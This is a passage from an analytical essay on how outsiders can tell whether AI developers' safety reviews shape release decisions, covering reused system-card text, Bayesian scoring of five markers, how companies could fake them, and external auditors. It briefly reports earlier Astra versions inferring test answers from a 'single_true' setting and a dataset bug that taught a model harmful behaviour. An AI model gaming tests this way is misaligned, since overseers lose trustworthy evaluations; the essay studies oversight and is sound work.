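AI developers make many of their changes before there is a final version to approve, as the surveillance court did with most of its own. During the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a bug in one dataset taught the model to engage in bad behaviour that it was only supposed to report. In tests, it was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue a harmful answer that someone else had started for it. Fixing the bug largely solved the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty data.

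Anthropic threw away part of an expensive training run because of those tests. The launch itself gave no sign of this, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic described it in a risk report two months after the release. Another company could discard training for the same reason without disclosing it, and would get no credit.

A developer could solve this by writing down its release plan before the review starts, including the date, customers and safeguards, and then logging each change with the finding that caused it. It could publish yearly totals even if the details had to stay secret. It would need to define in advance what counts as a substantial change, to avoid Walton's judgement calls, and to list cancelled plans as well as completed ones. Outsiders could then distinguish a developer whose reviews changed five of twenty launches from one whose reviews changed none, even if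 neither had refused a release.

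## How much of the text is carried over from earlier versions?

A company that reassesses the risks of each model should have something new to write each time, but one that only wants a record can reuse its last system card with a new model name and updated charts. Outsiders can check for this without the company's help by comparing the two published documents. Careful companies also reuse text, so which sentences a company copies and what has changed around them matter more than the total amount of copying.

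### Counting shared phrases

A common way to detect copying is to split each document into overlapping five-word sequences. "The model did not reach the threshold" has seven words and therefore three sequences, starting with "the model did not reach" and "model did not reach the". If A is the set of distinct sequences in the older document and B is the set in the newer one, two figures describe the overlap:

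Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Containment = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct sequences the two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either document. Containment divides the same count by the number of distinct sequences in the older document.

Suppose the older card has 400 distinct sequences, the newer one has 500, and they share 300. Together they have 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 distinct sequences, so the similarity is 300/600, or 0.5. The containment is 300/400, so 75% of the older card's sequences also appear in the newer one. These shared sequences make up 300/500, or 60%, of the newer card's sequences.

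Both figures are worth calculating because companies often add to a card without removing anything. If the newer card had 2,000 sequences, including all 400 from the older one, the similarity would be only 0.2, but the containment would be 100%.

Small edits can lower the similarity a lot. A 20-word sentence has 16 five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The similarity then falls to 11/21, or 0.52, even if the only change is the model's name. Replacing every model name with the same placeholder before counting prevents drops caused by name changes.

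Missing a change in meaning is the more serious error. Adding "not" to a long paragraph barely changes its similarity score but can reverse its conclusion. The scores are therefore best used to find passages worth reading side by side.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much text system cards carry over from earlier ones. The website Free Systems compares 28 model cards and puts the GPT-6 Astra card at about 28,000 words, but it doesn't appear to measure copying. ConductAtlas, which tracks edits to web pages, compared two versions of OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 card in September 2026 and found that only references and links had changed. Because both versions were of the same page, the comparison doesn't show how much text one model's card carries over to the next.

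Clinical notes give a rough idea of how much copied text to expect. *Half of words in clinical notes copied, pasted from prior visits* (Henry) reports on a study of more than 104 million notes about nearly 2 million patients, in which 50.1% of the text duplicated something already written about the same patient. Doctors were still treating those patients, so a system card that is half old text doesn't prove that nobody examined the model.

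### Which sentences a company should copy

A company that runs the same test on two models should describe it in the same words, or readers will wonder whether the test changed. The same applies to threshold definitions. Lawyers and outside partners may also have approved the wording, which is another good reason to keep it.

An outsider should compare the cards section by section, separating definitions and test descriptions from results, risk conclusions and accounts of safeguards. The strongest sign that a review only documented the decision is a risk conclusion that keeps the same wording after the model, the test results or the safeguards have changed. The conclusion may still be correct, but the company should have had to justify it again.

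### Four passages from OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's system cards suit this comparison because OpenAI publishes them often and in similar layouts. The following table compares passages from four of them: *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card. The counts ignore capitals and punctuation. They include model names, and a name such as "GPT-5.6" counts as one word.

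| Passage | Cards | Similarity | Older text that survives | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and filtering of training data | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 | 0.86 | 91% | The model |
| Result of a test of writing fast code for AI chips | GPT-5.6 and Astra | 0.82 | 88% | The model, with scores shown only in charts |
| Result of a test of debugging research experiments | GPT-5.6 and Astra | 0.55 | 76% | The model, which scored higher |
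| Verdict on AI that improves AI | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 59% | The model and some of the tests |

The highest-scoring passage is a general description of training data, which developers have little reason to change, so it is the least interesting. The only passage that contains a risk verdict has the lowest score.

OpenAI's verdicts on AI self-improvement in December 2025 and March 2026 share 28 consecutive words. Both times, OpenAI defined the High threshold as the ability of a good mid-career research engineer and wrote that the results "indicate we can rule this out". Between the two verdicts, it dropped a test of replicating AI research papers and replaced a test based on its engineers' code changes with a similar one. GPT-5.4 also did significantly better than the comparison models in data-science competitions.

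A third test used 20 research problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best score was 8% in the December card and 8.33% in the March card. In July, OpenAI explained that it had stopped using the test partly because some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, so part of the evidence behind both verdicts was weaker than it looked. OpenAI found and disclosed the fault, and its models may well have been far below the threshold anyway. But the March card repeated the sentence from the December card, with no sign that the evidence for it had changed.

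The debugging passage has a different weakness. In July, OpenAI wrote that its models still solved "only a subset" of difficult debugging tasks, so research debugging "remains not fully solved". In September, it repeated this about Astra, which had scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of the test's 41 bugs. The statement would be equally true of a model that fixed one bug or 40. OpenAI also kept the plural "the models", although the passage was now about Astra alone.

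OpenAI did add that Astra was below its indicative threshold for High on this test. That was relevant, but the accompanying text doesn't give the threshold, so a reader can't tell how close the model came.

### When the words stay and the verdict changes

The hacking sections of the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 cards also share a lot of text. Both list the same limitations of the same three tests and conclude that excelling on all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2 below High in December but treated GPT-5.4 as High in March, because GPT-5.4 had met the warning level on each test and OpenAI could no longer rule out that level of ability.

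The results had also changed. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 73.33% of scenarios simulating attacks on computer networks, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2. In the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI had warned that models would reach the High level "in the near future", and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in February. OpenAI kept the old explanation but changed the rating when the evidence changed, so judging this part of the review by the amount of copied text would have led to the wrong conclusion.

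The GPT-5.2 card also has more new material than its introduction suggests. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that its approach to safety was "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But it later reported that the faster version of GPT-5.2 refused fewer requests for sexual text, and that it had added safeguards in ChatGPT in response. Both the finding and the safeguards were new, although the card doesn't show whether the finding affected the launch.

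A company can also carry over an entire argument by citing an earlier document instead of copying its text. For the biological safeguards on GPT-5.4, OpenAI referred readers to the GPT-5 card, then seven months old. Matching five-word sequences between the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 cards can't measure how much either relies on that older card. An outsider should follow each such reference and ask whether the old safeguards were tested against a model as capable as the new one.

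### Anthropic changes a few words at a time

Anthropic publishes some of its main risk verdicts in separate reports, often as a short phrase. Its October 2025 pilot report called the risk of sabotage by its models "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026, it called the risk for Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". The verdicts rose again in April and August, reaching "low" for high-stakes settings in August.

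These phrases are too short for a five-word count to be much use, but together they show a steady rise. Somebody at Anthropic evidently reconsidered the wording each time, so automatic copying seems unlikely. It is unclear whether Anthropic dropped "completely" in February because the risk was higher or only to tidy the sentence.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reached the same conclusion about hacking for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. But it also based the second conclusion on its newer, harder tasks, and readers should hope to find new evidence like this when a conclusion stays the same.

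### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

BP's regional plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico is probably the best-known example of careless copying in a safety document. The 582-page plan was dated June 30, 2009, less than a year before an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge spill in April 2010. It listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* notes that none of these animals live near the Gulf. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005 and gave telephone numbers that no longer worked.

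The federal government had approved BP's oil spill response plan. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from PEER, an American group that represents public employees, suggests that no regulator had read it seriously. PEER's more important complaint was that the plan did not explain how to handle a deepwater blowout, the accident that happened. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill* attributes the plan's mention of walruses to text that BP took from an earlier plan for the Arctic.

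If so, comparing the plan with BP's previous plan for the Gulf might have missed the source. An outsider has to compare a document with others that its authors could have used, including other companies' documents. At a congressional hearing that June, lawmakers complained that the plans of four other large oil companies were nearly identical to BP's, and three of those plans also mentioned walruses.

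Repeated mistakes are especially good evidence of copying because two writers are unlikely to make the same one independently. OpenAI's December and March system cards both describe a test model as able to "execute commands similar to as a human", an error which the company had corrected by July. Both cards also make the same grammatical error in the verdict that ruled out self-improvement. These errors confirm that staff worked from the earlier text, but they have no bearing on safety. Copied text would matter more if it described a safeguard that the company no longer uses, or made a claim based on a test that it has dropped.

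### New words around an old conclusion

A company can also write every sentence from scratch and still never reconsider its conclusion. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire while flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the accident, said in a speech that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel (*Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, 2013).

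The Nimrod already had a safety case. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

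Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety" and recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", presumably so that writers would start by looking for danger. Counting copied phrases might not have revealed the fault he described, which was that the writers had assumed their conclusion in advance.

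For AI, an outsider can look for this by listing the verdict, the evidence and the threshold in each successive card. OpenAI's verdict on self-improvement stayed below High from GPT-5.2 to Astra, while OpenAI replaced most of the tests behind it. OpenAI gave sensible reasons, since one old test was becoming too easy and another was faulty. But when a company replaces its tests, readers can't see whether the next model would have crossed the old warning level. Reporting results from both the old and new tests for one release would solve this, and OpenAI did so for two biology tests it was retiring when it released Astra.

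That part of the Astra card also includes details that couldn't have been copied from an earlier version. Staff read records of the model's attempts at one of the tests being retired, which asked it to identify proteins that would bind to a target. They found that some earlier versions of Astra had inferred the number of correct answers from a setting with "single_true" in its name. Astra itself scored zero on that test, but someone had clearly looked closely at what the model was doing.

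### What small changes can reveal

Readers of routine documents often overlook the few sentences that have changed. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) examined the quarterly and annual reports of American companies from 1995 to 2014. Companies usually repeated text from their previous reports. An investor who bought shares in companies whose reports changed little, and bet against those whose reports changed a lot, would have earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month more than the risks would explain. Changes to the sections on risks, lawsuits and senior executives were especially informative. Share prices did not react when the reports came out, which suggests that investors had missed the changes. The reports were also getting harder to read closely. Annual reports were more than six times as long in 2014 as in 1995, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated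 Corporate Reports?* In *Lazy Prices*, repeated text was a good sign, because it usually meant that nothing bad had happened.

Deletions deserve as much attention as additions. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 was "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. The following March, it dropped that phrase but kept the same High rating. By July, it was reporting that scores on three of its four tests were above their warning levels.

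The verdict on self-improvement also became weaker. In December and March, OpenAI wrote that its models had no "plausible chance" of reaching High. In its July and September summaries, it wrote only that they did not reach High, which could describe a model that fell just short. OpenAI may not have meant anything by the change, but a reader who compared the cards would have reason to ask about it.

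### When reuse misleads

Small updates should have short cards that rely heavily on earlier ones. Writing 28,000 new words about a model that has barely changed would waste the time of testers who could be examining something more dangerous. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda to the GPT-6 cards, including one for an October update to GPT-6 Luna. A short card can still report new tests, as when OpenAI revised GPT-5.6 in August 2026 and included dedicated tests for users under 18 for the first time.

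The preview and final cards for GPT-5.6 are another case of innocent reuse. OpenAI used the same words for the main risk ratings in both because the cards covered the same three models, only weeks apart. Reuse is more suspicious when the new model is much more capable than the old one, because conclusions about the old model, like its test results, may not hold for the new one.

Legal requirements will also make cards more alike. California requires the same kinds of information for every new frontier model, and the EU's code of practice comes with a standard form for documenting models. A company that uses the same form for every model will produce similar documents, however carefully it thinks about each one. Outsiders should exclude the headings and any wording that the law prescribes before they count how much text is carried over.

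AI drafting causes the opposite problem. A developer can ask a model to rewrite last year's risk argument in new words, and the five-word similarity may fall close to zero even though nobody has reconsidered the argument. Rewording used to take some effort, so new text was at least weak evidence that a person had worked on it, but this is much less true now.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, looked for repeated sentence structures rather than repeated words, and found that models reuse them more than people do. They found 76% of the structures from the models' writing in the models' training data. A similar count might suggest that a model had drafted a system card, but it wouldn't show whether the review was thorough, since both models and people can write up either a thorough review or an empty one.

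Comparing claims can reveal reused reasoning even when the text has been reworded. For each card, an outsider can list the company's conclusions and the results and safeguards it relied on, then see which entries changed from one model to the next. An AI model can do much of this in minutes, although somebody should check its list against the originals. New wording shouldn't reassure anyone if the conclusions and reasons are all the same but the new model is far more capable.

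## How much can the markers prove together, and can they be faked?

An outsider who has checked all five markers for one release still has to combine the results, which will often conflict. Bayes' rule weights each result by comparing how likely it would be if the review shaped the decision with how likely it would be if the review only documented it. Simply counting the markers would give newly written text as much weight as a cancelled launch.

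### Multiplying the evidence

A marker's worth is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the review was decision-driving than if it was record-building. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratio₅

Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3, or three to one in favour, mean a probability of 75%. The percentages below are invented but consistent with the reasoning about each marker so far.

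| Marker | Decision-driving reviews that show it | Record-building reviews that show it | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished in time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Dissent recorded and answered | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.75 |
| A conclusion against release | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| Little reused text | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.7 |

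The last column compares how often the reviews in each group lack the marker. For timing, 10% of the reviews that shaped a decision lack it, against 40% of those that only documented one, a ratio of 0.25. Finishing too late is therefore strong evidence that a review didn't shape the decision, while finishing in time is only weak evidence that it did. A conclusion against release is strong evidence that a review shaped the decision, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't, because most good reviews don't end in one.

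If the outsider starts at even odds and finds all five markers, the odds that the review drove the decision become 1.5 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 1.3 = 46.8, a probability of 98%. With none of the five, the odds fall to 0.04, a probability of about 4%. Someone who started out thinking that only one review in five drove decisions would end at 92% after finding all five markers.

### Why 98% is too high

The multiplication is valid only if the markers occur independently within each group. If they do, all five would appear together in 5.6% of decision-driving reviews and 0.12% of record-building ones, which gives the ratio of 46.8.

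But one cause could produce most of the markers. A company with a good documentation team will publish on time, word its thresholds clearly, write up objections and delays, and update old text, whether or not the chief executive reads any of it. The markers would then tend to appear together. Suppose all five appear in 40% of decision-driving reviews and 8% of record-building ones. Every percentage in the table could still be right, but the joint ratio would be 40/8, or 5, which would raise a 50% probability that the review drove the decision to 83%. The conclusion against release would raise it to 80% on its own, so the other four markers would add only about three percentage points.

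An outsider should judge each new marker by how surprising it is given the ones already found. Markers from separate sources deserve more weight. A leaked launch date, a critique from an outside tester and a delay that customers noticed are unlikely to share a cause, whereas five favorable markers in one system card may all come from the same few writers.

### A study that could measure the ratios

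Nobody appears to have measured these ratios, for AI companies or anyone else. A study could estimate them from past reviews whose real influence came out later through lawsuits, inquiries or opened archives. Two such cases are the citizenship question proposed for the 2020 census and the Nimrod safety case.

The study would need two teams. One would read the internal records and decide whether each review could have changed the decision, looking for evidence such as a plan drafted for a bad result or a memo that reached the decision-maker before the commitment. The other team would see only what was public on the day of the decision, with names removed, and score the five markers without knowing how the case ended. Comparing the two sets of answers would give a ratio for each marker.

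Fifty reviews of each kind would be enough for a rough answer. Suppose 30 of the reviews that shaped a decision had fixed their thresholds in advance, compared with 10 of those that only documented one. The marker would then be three times as common in the first group, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 5.5 times. That would show that the marker is useful, but how useful would remain uncertain. Measuring how the markers overlap would take many more cases, since five yes-or-no markers have 32 possible combinations.

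The harder problem is that lawsuits follow disasters, so reviews that end up in court may differ from the thousands that nobody examined, even those of the same kind. A better sample would be every review that one agency carried out in a given year, taken from files that became public for unrelated reasons. Even then, ratios from drug approval or aviation might not apply to AI companies, which review their own products and release them every few weeks.

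### What each marker costs to fake

A company that only wants a record will produce any marker that costs less than the record is worth. In the earlier worked example, the record was worth 1 and the release of a safe model was worth 10. Here are the five markers from cheapest to dearest:

1. **New wording.** An AI model can rewrite last year's system card in minutes.
2. **Publication on time.** This takes some late nights and a deadline for the testers. Finishing before the decision is harder, but outsiders can seldom date the decision, so a company need only get the visible dates right.
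3. **Recorded dissent.** A company can invite mild critics and print objections that it already knows how to answer. The price rises if the critic is independent and free to publish, because the company may then have to print something it can't answer.
4. **Fixed thresholds.** A precise limit costs nothing if no model will come near it for years. A limit that the next model might cross is expensive, since the company must then hold the model back or explain itself in public, as xAI had to over its limit on lying.
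5. **A conclusion against release.** Cancelling a model that nobody would have bought is free. Withholding a safe model that customers are waiting for costs the full 10, ten times what the record is worth.

A company can meet most of the markers by giving up a little or a lot, so an outsider should score how much it gave up. Forgone revenue is the best evidence on the list because a company can't recover it by writing a document. Outsiders still need to check whether the company had other reasons for forgoing it, such as a shortage of computing power.

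A marker also loses value once companies know that someone is watching it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. In the table, 60% of decision-driving reviews and 20% of record-building ones have thresholds fixed in advance. If half of the record-building companies without such thresholds adopt them for show, the record-building figure also rises to 60%. The ratio then falls from 3:1 to 1:1, and the marker no longer helps outsiders tell the two kinds of review apart.

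A missing report can become more informative as publishing one becomes routine. California now requires a report by launch day, so nearly every company should have one. If 99% of companies whose reviews shape decisions comply, and 95% of those whose reviews only document them, an on-time report has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, while a missing one has a ratio of 0.2.

Demanding the markers is still worthwhile, because even if a company writes down a threshold purely for appearance, an employee, a journalist or a court can hold the company to it. The demand may therefore improve behaviour even though it makes the markers unreliable as evidence. To preserve some reliable evidence, outsiders could choose what to check only after the documents are published. For example, they could pick one risk conclusion at random and trace it back through every earlier card.

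### What the existing scorecards measure

Several groups already grade AI companies on their public commitments and disclosure, using more careful methods than a tally of five markers. But a company can improve both without changing how it makes release decisions.

The ratings by Stelling and colleagues come nearest to measuring the threshold marker. The twelve companies' frameworks scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic) overall, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development, and leave unclear who could veto a release. Low marks are informative because a reader can't predict decisions from a vague rule, but a high mark would show only that the company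 had made a clear promise.

The July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies, compares how seven of them reported tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller related model ran to 122 pages, including 36 on the most severe risks. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages, including eight on those risks. DeepSeek's 22-page report on its R1 model contained nothing on safety evaluations, and the institute found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3. Page counts distinguish companies that disclose something from those that disclose nothing, but among companies that do disclose, they mostly measure how much each one wrote.

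*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on nine features, such as who ran the tests and what access they had, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had evaluated (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how the company had chosen and paid the evaluators (0.15). The scale scores only disclosure, so a report that disclosed having no independent review, and justified that, would earn full marks for review.

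*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, gathers about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model and test pairings, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% limit about half the time. These problems make it harder to tell whether a result is right. The cards also leave out most decisions taken during testing, including commitments made before a test is run, because such decisions rarely appear in published documents. An outsider would need to see those commitments to judge whether a threshold was set before the test.

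Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* checked 412 claims from 68 model cards on the Hugging Face website and 24 reports from HELM, a set of public benchmarks. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. Even a well-supported claim doesn't show that a review shaped the release decision, because the people in charge may not have read the review.

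Of these schemes, *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) comes closest to a test of influence. It rates each safety claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, whose weights add up to 100. One category, worth 12 points, covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and another, also worth 12, covers who judged the evidence and who could challenge them. The remaining 76 points go to matters such as scope, test methods and safeguards, so a company could score 76 without naming a decision-maker or a result that would have changed the plan. For judging influence, the separate scores in those two categories would be more useful than the total.

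Samadi also reports confidence in the evidence separately from the quality of the document, so a well-organised card that relies on secret data gets a good score and a warning. An outsider could similarly state how many of the five markers could be checked.

### Three reviews, scored

The table below applies the five markers to one review each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. "Mixed" means the evidence points both ways, and "cannot tell" means the public record isn't enough to decide.

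| Marker | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished in time | Yes: the weapons finding changed the safeguards at launch | Cannot tell: the safety report gives only the month | Yes: the first alarming result came almost four weeks before launch |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Mixed: an existing rule required caution, but Anthropic loosened a security standard eight days earlier | Mixed: the alert existed already, but no score defined the critical level | Yes: OpenAI had defined Critical in 2025 |
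| Dissent recorded and answered | Cannot tell: the published critiques came five months later | Cannot tell: Google publishes test results, not testers' objections | Cannot tell: OpenAI's launch posts omit its advisory group's view |
| A conclusion against release as planned | Yes: stronger safeguards | No: released with no visible change | Yes: delay and restricted access |
| Little reused text | Yes: about 30 pages of new alignment tests | Yes: an old conclusion, but harder tests behind it | Mixed: some stock verdicts, some close new analysis |

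If "mixed" and "cannot tell" each count as a ratio of 1, and we start from even odds, the invented ratios give odds of 7.8 (a probability of 89%) for Claude Opus 4, 0.87 (46%) for Gemini 3 Pro and 18 (95%) for Astra. Allowing for overlap among the markers lowers the two high figures. Counting only the strongest marker for each would leave both at 80%, so the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little.

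The figure for Gemini 3 Pro is low mostly because information is missing. Two of its five answers are "cannot tell", and the only marker against it is that nothing visible changed. Google also had less to react to, because it found that the model reached none of the company's critical levels, whereas OpenAI rated Astra at the highest level it defines.

Outsiders can also be too quick to give a "yes" for added safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, in which Meta rated chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards and acceptable after them. A company could write the same account whether its review prompted the safeguards or it had planned them from the start. The "yes" for Claude Opus 4 is better supported because Anthropic applied a package of protections that it had not required for any earlier model.

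### Penalising the companies that publish

Scoring companies by their published flaws is unfair to those that disclose more. METR's nine objections to one section of an Anthropic report are public because Anthropic gave METR the material and let it publish. Such a ranking would put Anthropic near the bottom and leave out DeepSeek.

The ratios have the same defect if "cannot tell" always gets a ratio of 1. xAI published a score showing that Grok Code Fast 1 failed the company's own limit on lying, and critics have used it against xAI ever since. If xAI had left the score out, an outsider would have had to write "cannot tell", and xAI would have looked better.

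Silence should therefore have its own likelihood ratio. If 10% of companies whose reviews shape decisions publish nothing, compared with 30% of companies whose reviews only document them, the ratio is one third. Silence would then lower even odds to a 25% chance that the review shaped the decision. Samadi applies a similar rule, giving little or no credit for anything a company doesn't report but allowing partial credit for a redaction it explains.

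Silence is a bad sign only while companies whose safety reviews shape release decisions keep publishing. If harsh coverage persuades another 20% of those companies to stop, silence becomes as common among them as among companies whose reviews only document decisions. Its likelihood ratio then rises to 1, and critics can no longer use it to tell the two groups apart.

Critics can reduce that danger by putting the same question to every company. When Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for some users for almost a year, the natural next step was to ask its competitors whether they had checked their own. A scorecard can also show how many markers each company let outsiders check and how many it passed. The more open companies should still be scrutinised, because candour doesn't show that a review shaped a release decision.

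### What an auditor could check

For each marker, the decisive evidence is inside the company:

| Marker | Record to ask for | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A log of when the decision-maker received each result, with the dates of customer contracts | Whether bad news could still have changed the plan |
| Thresholds | Every saved version of the warning scores, and a list of all test runs | Whether someone chose the limit, or the run, after seeing the results |
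| Dissent | Drafts with reviewers' comments, and the advisory group's recommendation | Which objections disappeared before publication |
| Conclusions against release | The release plan from before the review, and a list of abandoned models | What the review changed |
| Reused text | The drafting history of each repeated conclusion | Whether anyone reconsidered it |

Staff who know that an auditor will read a log may write what they think the auditor wants to see. Automatic time stamps are harder to fake than meeting minutes. An auditor could also ask the chief executive, before the results arrive, to write down which findings would stop the launch, and keep the answer sealed until afterwards. This record comes closer than any other to showing that a review meets the definition of decision-driving, because it also covers findings the review did not produce.

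Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. The two-page accord asks the outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's internal controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A committee of independent directors then receives the auditor's reports.

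An auditor with that task might never look at a release decision. The controls include monitoring a model's abilities and stopping it from breaking into other systems, and they could all work perfectly at a company that ignores its safety reviews. The timetable is also loose. The companies' minimum standards for these controls are not due until January 31, a month after the auditors are due, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

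The best guide to what they may see is the access outside evaluators already have. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and linked the step to the accord. METR will publish its results. If this access includes release plans and the criticism of draft risk reports, METR could fill in much of the table above for Anthropic.

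OpenAI's terms are narrower. In November it signed up four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The list of resources quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes model versions, source code, test data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, but not records of release decisions. The assignments are also technical. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes six weeks spent examining how well the company's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitment under the accord, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

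Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Much of the evidence about whether a review influenced a release decision is what people said to each other, so this rule could keep the most relevant findings private.

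However, Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. Outsiders would then see the refusal, which a system card never shows. More than 100 researchers and others go further in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking companies to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ from those of the company's own employees. If the auditors hired this month are given that right, outsiders will be able to read about disagreements that companies now settle in private.
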